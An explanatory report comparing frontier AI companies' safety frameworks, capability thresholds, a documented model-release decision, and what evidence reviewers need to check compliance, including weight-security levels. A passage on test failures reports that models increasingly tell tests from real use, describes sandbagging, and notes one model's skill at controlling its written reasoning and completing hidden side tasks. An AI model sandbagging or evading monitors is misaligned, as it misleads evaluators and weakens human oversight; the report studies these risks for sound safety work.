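OpenAI now has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) calls the older document the foundation for its approach. Because the newer one covers more risks and the two may define catastrophic risk differently, a reviewer could reach different conclusions depending on which one they used.

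### What the frameworks have in common

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), published in February days before the Paris summit, summarised what companies, governments and researchers then thought a good framework should contain. It grouped the contents into three areas: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* stresses that a developer should choose its tests, its safeguards and the results that would cause concern before it builds the model, when it has less reason to skew those choices.

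METR's list is more detailed. Its December 2025 edition has nine elements and records which companies include each. In the table, a *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer must apply stated safeguards or halt.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
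| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Stated timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |

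Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, is a surprising inclusion because it is much less prominent as a model developer than the other five. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had only four.

Part of the difference is that Cohere's framework covers different dangers. Most of the frameworks concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, while Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. A business customer could face these problems this year, and a threshold for some future ability is less useful against them. But companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised a framework on severe risks, so a company that wrote about other risks still has to fulfill that promise.

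METR recorded only whether an element was present, so commitments that it counts the same way can differ greatly in strength. For example, it credits both G42 and Nvidia with weight security. G42 has four levels of security for model weights, and the highest is meant to withstand state-backed thieves. In the passage that METR quotes, Nvidia says it will "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" when a model shows frontier abilities, and will use "rigorous security protocols".

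*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an Oxford comparison that found developers' safety frameworks increasingly share a structure. They still differ in terminology and specificity, and they make little use of the existing literature on risk management.

### Where the eight practices went

The table shows how the frameworks treat each of the eight practices on the White House and Seoul lists. It draws on METR's excerpts, the 2026 documents from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of all twelve frameworks for the French non-profit SaferAI.

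| Practice on the lists | What the frameworks contain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and testing | Nine of the twelve state when or how often they test. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model "prior to the first external deployment". | A rule, for severe risks |
| Information sharing | OpenAI will report incidents to authorities where the law requires it. In 2025 Google DeepMind was "aiming" to tell governments about certain dangerous models. | Mostly a statement of intent |
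| Model weights | Eleven of the twelve describe protections. Some tie the strength of the protection to the model's abilities. | A rule, of very uneven strength |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Cohere lists bug bounties, meaning payments for reported flaws, among its security controls. Google DeepMind gave them as one safeguard that it might use. | An example of a safeguard, seldom a duty |
| AI-generated audio and images | None of METR's nine elements deals with labelling. | Left to other company documents |
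| Public reporting | In 2025 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to publish information about their models or test results. Google DeepMind did not promise to publish test results. | A rule at some companies |
| Research on societal risks | Cohere and Nvidia list discrimination as a risk. Google DeepMind and OpenAI list manipulation. None of METR's elements is a research programme. | Left to other documents, or nowhere |
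| Social benefit | OpenAI opens with its mission to benefit humanity. Amazon mentions "solving global challenges" when it explains why automated research matters. | A statement of purpose |

Testing and weight security are the only two of the eight White House commitments that became rules across most of the industry. The testing rule is narrower than the original commitment, because the frameworks mostly left out red-teaming for societal risks.

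The Seoul text asked for frameworks only on severe risks and did not require companies to write down how they would carry out the eight practices. Developers kept to this narrow scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes the frameworks as methods for managing "large-scale risks to public safety and national security" and discusses why they include only selected dangers. Google DeepMind leaves other risks to Google's wider set of AI responsibility practices. An outsider who compares a company's conduct only with its framework therefore checks less than half of what the company agreed to at Seoul.

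A company may still follow a practice that is missing from its framework. The Future of Life Institute praised Google DeepMind for strong watermark protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept their promises on marking AI-generated content best and their promises on weight security worst, the opposite of what one would expect from the frameworks. Some of that gap may come from what companies disclose, since outsiders can check for a watermark but cannot inspect a security programme. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to treat a rule in a framework as proof that the company follows it.

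The frameworks improve most on the lists in securing model weights. Google DeepMind now recommends a security level for particular dangerous abilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the April 2026 version raised the level for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a requirement that more than one person approve access.

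The smaller developers are less consistent. Cohere gives staff access according to their role and only when they need it, and adds that "internal access to unreleased model weights is even more strenuously restricted". It names specific controls but doesn't say what kind of attacker they would stop. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, promises to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and eventually for states. But that promise takes effect only "if and when we observe evidence" that its models have become proficient at one of the dangerous tasks it tracks, so it doesn't cover theft that happens before Magic has tested for those abilities.

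Social benefit affects a decision in only one of the clauses quoted here. That clause allows Google DeepMind to accept weaker protection for a model's weights if the company judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

### China's own commitments

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese developers signed a separate list called the AI Safety Commitments. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) attributes the document to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. METR's index lists an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on how the Chinese commitments mirror the Seoul ones. The article's title names DeepSeek, so the Chinese list extended similar promises to at least one important developer that had not signed at Seoul.

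*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found no published safety frameworks from the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report found none from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhipu AI and Z.ai are the same company, so the two sources cover five Chinese developers.

Some of these developers do have safety practices, but outsiders have no document to check them against. The Institute credited Z.ai with parts of a system for responding to incidents and with measures against threats from models used inside the company. Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a separate security team.

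The Institute's reviewers criticised these companies for deferring to government guidance on the most extreme risks, calling this "complete passivity". A Chinese developer could answer that it already works under state regulation, and the Institute attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's rating to that regulation. This is a reasonable defence for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which made no promise at Seoul, but not for Z.ai, which did. The Seoul text doesn't exempt companies with a strict regulator at home.

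### Whether publishing keeps the Seoul promise

On the narrowest reading, a company kept its promise by publishing a framework, because publication was the only part of the Seoul text with a deadline. METR keeps an index of these documents but warns that inclusion is not an endorsement of their contents.

But the Seoul text also called for thresholds and, in the extreme case, a halt. By METR's December 2025 count, only six of the twenty signatories, the ones with all nine elements, had thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. The Future of Life Institute has since reported that four of those six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

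A company with a gap in METR's table may still have kept its Seoul commitments. METR looked for thresholds defined by a model's abilities, but the Seoul text would also allow other kinds, such as an overall level of risk. Cohere's compliance is harder to defend because METR found no condition in its framework for halting development or deployment.

Even when a company included the right elements, its clauses may not bind it tightly. Google DeepMind's clause on weight security is the clearest example. When a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, the company can accept the security risk if it applies the recommended level of security, if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, or if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate".

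The clause obliges Google DeepMind to make an assessment, but not to reach any particular level of security. If an auditor found that the company was protecting such a model well below the recommended level, the auditor could not call this a breach if the company had judged the lower level adequate. Under the framework, the company can base that judgement on its protection matching what other developers give to similar models.

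There is a serious argument for writing the clause this way. If a competitor has already released a similar model with few safeguards, a company that keeps strict safeguards on its own model prevents little harm and bears the whole burden. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. But if several companies reason this way at once, each can point to the others, and the common standard can drop without anyone deciding to lower it. Stelling and colleagues found comparisons with competitors in several frameworks and raised the same worry. The argument seems to me strongest for models that are already freely available and weakest for the most capable model in the world, because no competitor has a similar one.

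Other clauses are stricter. Google DeepMind's framework requires the company to assess a new frontier model before its first external release. It allows an exception for low-risk releases, for example to a few trusted testers, if the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. This is close to a proper rule for exceptions because it specifies on what grounds an exception is allowed and who must approve it, but it sets no time limit and doesn't require the company to tell anyone outside.

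Under its framework, OpenAI tests models before deployment against pass levels it set in advance, but its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Two careful people could therefore disagree about the same results, which the British drafters of 2023 hoped to avoid. Discretion can also make a company more cautious. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

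Stelling and colleagues found this kind of latitude in most of the twelve frameworks. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for steps as important as pausing development, and often promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them. The frameworks were better on procedure, and ten of the twelve explained reasonably clearly how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better for helping a company learn than for helping outsiders hold it to account. They accepted that the flexibility may be sensible while the science is so uncertain.

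The Seoul text allows for that uncertainty on condition that companies announce and explain any change of approach. But under a clause like Google DeepMind's, a company can accept less than its recommended level of security for one model without changing its framework, and so without announcing anything. It could keep that freedom and still meet the Seoul condition by naming each such model and explaining why it accepted less.

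## Capability thresholds and the actions tied to them

The strictest clauses in the safety frameworks share one form: if a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place before doing Z. Z is usually releasing the model but can also be training it further. AI policy writers call this an if-then commitment, and X is the capability threshold. In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, listed such commitments among the practical ways to reduce severe failures.

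Tying safeguards to a capability threshold makes agreement easier. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help to build a weapon can still sign, because they expect the safeguards never to be required. The main difficulty is telling when a model has reached the threshold.

### Building a threshold

A developer has to make six decisions to turn "manage severe risks" into a rule. Biological weapons are a convenient example because most of the frameworks cover them.

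1. Choose a harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits itself to catastrophes. For new kinds of weapon, that means events at least as bad as COVID-19.

2. Describe how a model could contribute. Developers call this a threat model. A science graduate might use a model to get past the steps where amateurs usually fail, or a well-funded team might use one in place of a specialist it can't recruit. These two dangers call for different abilities.

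3. State the ability that would matter. Google DeepMind looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need in order to cause the harm.

4. Design tests that give early warning. Safeguards take time to build, so a test has to react before the model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer between the two. The company dropped that figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to say how large a buffer should be.

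5. Name the safeguards, and what the company may not do without them.

6. Decide who rules on the result. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already create, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve it too.

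The fifth decision makes the rule binding, and Anthropic has changed its position on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The current policy lists safeguards that the company plans to apply whatever its rivals do. It also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

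### Three biological thresholds

The table gives one threshold from each of three developers. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording is as METR quoted it in December 2025. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, so its wording may have changed.

| Developer | If a model can | Tests | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Virology tasks; experts who try to get help with a weapon | Filters that block dangerous exchanges, bounties for people who find ways round them, security against theft |
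| OpenAI ("High") | give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tests before deployment, with pass levels set in advance | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment; security controls during development |
| Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") | give "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding to expected harm "at severe scale" | Assessment before the first external release | A recommended level of weight security; measures against misuse |

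OpenAI's threshold is the easiest of the three to test in an experiment, because it counts the model's help only if that help goes beyond what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Researchers could give one group of novices the model and another group the older tools, have both attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of the dangerous one, and compare the results. Developers call this an uplift trial. But the threshold doesn't specify how large a difference is "meaningful", and nobody can run the last part of the experiment, in which someone makes the weapon.

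Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to measure because it depends on expected harm, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. An evaluator has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, which no laboratory test can measure, as well as how often they would succeed and how much the model changes both numbers.

A company could avoid such judgements by using a test score as the threshold. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Anyone with access to the test can then check the result, but the score may be a poor measure of the danger. Microsoft chose descriptive thresholds because it considered them more flexible while the science is still developing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that a company always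 has another threshold to monitor.

### From test scores to a release

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 is a well-documented case of a developer applying its thresholds. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, which has looser filters on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

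Two biological and chemical thresholds applied. The known-weapons threshold is the one in the table above. A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold if it can stand in for scarce expertise, so that a team with millions of dollars could use it to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reported these results for Mythos 5.1:

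| Test | Relevant threshold | Level that Anthropic treats as notable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Known weapons | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Known weapons | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | Known weapons | All 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting how RNA sequences behave, and designing new ones | Novel weapons | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Above that level on both parts |
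| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Novel weapons | Better than a standard protein model | Above that level |

Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold for known weapons and treated it as if it had. The DNA result suggested that the model had not crossed it, but the company gave that result little weight because it doubts that the grading reflects whether the designs would work. It plans to drop the test.

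The novel-weapons decision was harder because the model had passed the lower of Anthropic's two marks on the RNA task, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best human. Anthropic regards these tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a pass leads to further review.

For the closer look, the company asked experts to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the kind of rare insight a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

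In a separate exercise, five biologists with PhDs spent 16 hours working with language-model specialists to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic nevertheless decided, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. Its testers had found that the model rarely produced new ideas, built on weak questions instead of challenging them, sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and presented guesses as firm figures. A user needed real expertise to catch these mistakes. In June Anthropic had said that the same decision about the previous model, Mythos 5, was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

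Anthropic then released the model with the safeguards for known weapons and with wider blocks on biology research that could be misused. If a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections of at least the known-weapons standard to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. Because it had already widened the blocks, finding that this model had crossed the threshold would probably have changed little for users.

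Outsiders can check much of this because the cut-offs, the scores and the definition of the threshold are public. Readers can see, for example, that the numerical tests alone did not decide the novel-weapons question. The experts' ratings are harder to check. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed that the model probably fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but objected that the decision relied too heavily on the subjective opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that no third party had checked it.

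### Why a test can fail to give warning

A test stops being useful once every new model passes it. On the virology questions, Anthropic's three latest models at the time scored between 0.55 and 0.59, far above the experts' 0.221, so the test could no longer show how close any of them was to a more dangerous capability. Automated tests of AI research had the same problem. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them, and Anthropic did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied more on its staff's experience of using the model every day.

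Anthropic also tested whether a version of the model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but they would be more convincing if a company made them before it saw the score, since it could otherwise dismiss any unwelcome result by finding fault with its own test.

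Low scores can also mislead, because a failed test shows only that the model did not manage the task with the tools, time and prompting it had. Developers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*, and Anthropic says it is difficult even for experienced scientists. Models trained to be harmless may refuse a dangerous task that they could do, so Anthropic gave some of the biological tests to a "helpful-only" version without that training. That version still refused occasionally.

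Giving a model more resources can also change its result. In the standard RNA task, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing and a million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded attempts by an older model to learn from. With these, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The LessWrong review estimated that the human participants in the standard task received two to ten times the model's resources, valuing people's time at $150 to $250 an hour and the tokens at $50.

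Weak elicitation affected the novel-weapons decision. Anthropic suspected that the helpful-only version its experts had used was somewhat worse than the released model in the same areas where they had found it weak. The company saw similar weaknesses in the released model and kept its conclusion, but with slightly less confidence.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and repeating the test doesn't help if the model recognises it every time. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. The worst case is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks,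 which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor.

Weak elicitation and sandbagging both bias results towards finding that the model has not reached the threshold. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues for intermediate warning levels to correct this. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests, in its threshold for automated research, that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible.

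### A threshold met by expectation

That research threshold is the best recent example of how much a company can decide for itself. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new text, in which the company "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based the finding on its overall pace and the abilities it expects later models to have, not on anything it had seen in current ones.

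Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate.
- The baseline is whichever is faster: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest it has achieved without such help over at least three generations of models.
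- It must be plausible that the automation of research accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company that doubled its rate would therefore achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, not an 18-fold one.

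The threshold involves a lot of judgement despite the arithmetic. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and "plausible" and "likely" are not defined numerically. The company revised this threshold in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level.

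Anthropic's public position moved quickly that autumn:

- **1 September:** The system card for Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic had not observed a sustained doubling caused by AI, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers.
- **26 October:** The first version of the S-1 warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
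- **2 November:** An amendment added that this had already happened in the past, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November:** The system card for Mythos 5.2 concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- **10 November:** Anthropic declared the threshold met. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

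METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Zinner pointed out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the system card assesses only Mythos 5.2, while the filing reflects what Anthropic expects from its research as a whole. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he discussed the system card's finding under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for this risk.

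In September, the policy already covered acceleration that Anthropic expected, but the system card's stated reason was that the company had not *observed* a doubling. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic expected one, which made the later change hard to foresee.

A good reason to count expectations is that by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is finished, so a rule triggered by the benchmark will take effect late. But a forecast is much harder to check than a test score. In the filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner noted that METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts because the company had redacted them, along with other material that it thought could help competitors move faster.

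It is also unclear what actions must follow. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, deeper tests of its models' behaviour, and records of all critical AI development, which other AI systems search for threats. The plan also includes progress reports reviewed by at least one outside party. But a separate clause requires a full outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming any such model, so it could argue that the clause does not yet apply. According to the filing, the company is still "evaluating the implications".

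Even so, the written threshold helps outsiders hold Anthropic to its policy. They can quote the definition and the date Anthropic declared it met, and ask whether each planned measure is in place. The policy promises a risk report every three to six months. The last one came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027, and readers can check whether it covers these measures and who reviewed it. If Anthropic had promised only to manage the risks of faster research, outsiders would have had no specific threshold or list of measures to check.

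### Declaring a threshold crossed without proof

Companies had taken precautions without proof before. Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Waiting for proof would have been a poor alternative, because the most direct proof would be a novice building a weapon with a model's help, while an unnecessary filter mostly inconveniences biologists. Precautions can also save effort, since Anthropic spends less time debating whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place.

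The objection is that this blurs the rule, because calling a threshold "met" might mean that a model demonstrated the ability, that the company could not rule it out, or that the company expects a later model to have it. An outsider who sees only the word "met" can't tell what the model can do or compare developers. A company can also more easily withdraw safeguards it adopted without declaring a threshold crossed, because no written rule requires them.

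Safeguards can change over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for harm. The change may well have been right, but a month later Anthropic described Fable 5.1's biology safeguards as the same ones it had deployed with Fable 5, which could mean either the original settings or the looser ones.

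Precaution is easiest to defend when a company applies the safeguards immediately. Anthropic did this in biology, where it was unsure what its model could do and accepted that the safeguards would block some customers. But in AI research, it declared a threshold met before it had worked out what meeting it required. A company can act early and keep the rule clear if it states in each declaration whether the ability is observed, expected or just not ruled out, which safeguards are now in force, and what evidence would justify removing them.

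## What evidence each kind of promise needs

Anyone can confirm that Anthropic declared its research threshold met on 10 November 2026, because the filing is public. Checking whether the company has begun the security research it planned for that situation would require internal records. If a company had promised not to train a certain model, even internal records might not show whether it kept the promise, since staff who broke it would have little reason to write that down.

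The evidence worth asking for therefore depends on the kind of promise. The voluntary lists and safety frameworks contain six main kinds.

| Kind of promise | Example | Evidence that is usually enough | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish something | Post a safety framework by a set date | The public document, with a saved and dated copy | The document lacks the promised contents, or the company later edits it without notice |
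| Set up a body or role | Form a board committee | Appointment records, minutes, interviews with members | The committee exists but has no power or never uses it |
| Follow a procedure before each release | Test every new frontier model | A full list of releases, with a dated test report and approval for each | The list omits a release, or someone wrote the report afterwards |
| Act when a condition is met | Add safeguards once a model reaches a threshold | Test results, the dated decision, and a check that the safeguards work | The company never tested for the condition, so it never had to act |
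| Keep something in a given state | Hold model weights at a stated level of security | Continuous logs and repeated attack tests | The test was true only of that day, or the logs missed the intruder |
| Refrain from something | Train no model above a stated size | Computing records, physical measurements, reports by employees | The evidence covers only known sites, or the people who know stay silent |

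Checking a promise to publish something takes a few minutes. Checking a promise to set up a body, such as a committee, takes a little more work, because meeting records can prove that the committee met without showing that it did anything. A reviewer could ask the members separately what they last sent back for more work, then look for the revised document.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts a reviewer's possible sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails. Operational sources include staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer watches a task from start to finish. Technical sources include system logs and the models themselves. Operational and technical sources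 can show where staff habits differ from the written procedure, but they also expose more secrets and take up more staff time. A reviewer checking only whether a company has appointed a head of security does not need its system logs.

Checking a promise about every release requires a list of releases from a source other than the test reports, because a model released without testing would have no report. Public announcements and the list of models on sale to customers are better starting points, although neither covers models that only staff use.

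A reviewer checking a promise to act on a condition needs three dates: when the test result came in, when the company decided that the condition was met, and when the safeguard began working. The reviewer also needs the results of tests that found nothing alarming. Magic's promise on theft, for instance, takes effect only when the company observes evidence of dangerous abilities, so a reviewer who saw no such evidence would want to know how thoroughly Magic had looked for it.

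### How many records to check

Suppose a company logs every occasion on which someone opens its model weights, and 1% of the entries show a breach of the rules. A randomly chosen entry is clean with probability 0.99, so 300 random entries are all clean with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking 300 random entries therefore finds at least one breach about 95% of the time. This works about as well for a log of ten million entries as for one of a hundred thousand.

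If all 300 entries are clean, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the breach rate is below 1%. That may be good enough for a rule about paperwork, but not for preventing theft, because a thief needs only one breach, and a rate just below 1% in a log of ten million entries still allows almost 100,000. Finding breaches at a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 entries. For anything rarer, it works better to search for suspicious patterns, such as unusually large transfers, and use the random sample to check the search.

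Sampling works badly for small numbers of important decisions. If a company made 20 releases and 2 of them broke the rule, the chance that 5 randomly chosen releases are all clean is:

(18/20) × (17/19) × (16/18) × (15/17) × (14/16) ≈ 0.55

The reviewer finds a breach only about 45% of the time. Checking 10 releases raises that to 76%. Reaching 95% takes 16 of the 20, so it makes sense to read them all.

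The same problem affects a common auditing method that Homewood and colleagues describe. The company turns each promise into a set of specific controls, and the reviewer tests some of them at random. Their example has five controls for keeping a model's safety case accurate after release. If one were missing, a reviewer who tested two would find the gap 40% of the time.

These figures hold only if the log is complete and the reviewer, rather than the company, chooses which entries to sample and can recognise a breach from the record.

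### Weight security, from "invest" to evidence

One heading on the 2023 White House list is "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". An invoice for security spending would be enough to show that a company had done this. To promise a level of security for its model weights, a company has to say which attackers it intends to stop.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strength of the attacker each is meant to withstand, and lists measures for each level. The levels are cumulative, so a system at level 3 also needs everything from levels 1 and 2. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts before defining the levels.

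| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the records and tests RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An access log; internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Logs of all sensitive interactions; tracking of weight copies; outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Continuous monitoring; a well-funded outside attack team with access to designs and code |
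| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Logs protected in hardware; automated and manual attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; active searches for unknown flaws |

A company could then promise that from 1 July it will protect every copy of its frontier models' weights with RAND's SL3 measures, and will list any measure it has replaced with another. Four pieces of evidence would largely show that it had kept this promise.

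1. An inventory of every copy. RAND's researchers warned that a thief can take a less secure copy however well the company guards the main one.
2. The access log, compared with the list of people and programs that have permission to read the weights. An entry with no matching permission is a breach or an error, and the company should be able to explain which.
3. The attack team's report. It should include the length of the test, the access the team started with, whether it reached the weights, and the results of a second test after the company fixed the flaws. At SL3 the team also plays the part of a dishonest employee.
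4. A test of the log itself. The attackers know exactly what they did and when, so a reviewer can look for those actions in the log. If half of them are missing, a clean log from an ordinary week proves little.

The US government reportedly wants similar records for models that companies submit to it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), submitted models are to stay in high-security environments during a 30-day review, with detailed access logs.

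Even a good attack test can mislead, because a failed attack shows only that one team with one budget did not get in. The absence of any known theft is even weaker evidence of security. RAND's researchers noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

RAND described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company "at SL3" has not passed an established test. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the higher levels ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. A company therefore has to list the measures it relies on as well as name the level, because a reviewer can only check the measures.

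Two later projects extended the levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the top level, SL5, which RAND had judged impossible to reach in 2024. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 highly skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar levels to the know-how behind a model. Access logs are much weaker evidence that this know-how is secure, because an employee can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation.

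#### What a company can publish without helping thieves

Security teams have good reasons to limit what they disclose, even to reviewers. Homewood and colleagues give the case of an Amazon Web Services insider who spotted a configuration error during a cloud security review and later used it to get into the bank Capital One's stored data. But a company can publish a good deal about the strength of its security without describing the route to the weights:

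- the level it claims, the models covered, and any listed measure it has not adopted, unless naming the gap would help an attacker
- the name of the attack team, the dates of the test and the kind of access the team had
- whether the team reached the weights, and how many serious flaws it found
- how many of those flaws the company has fixed

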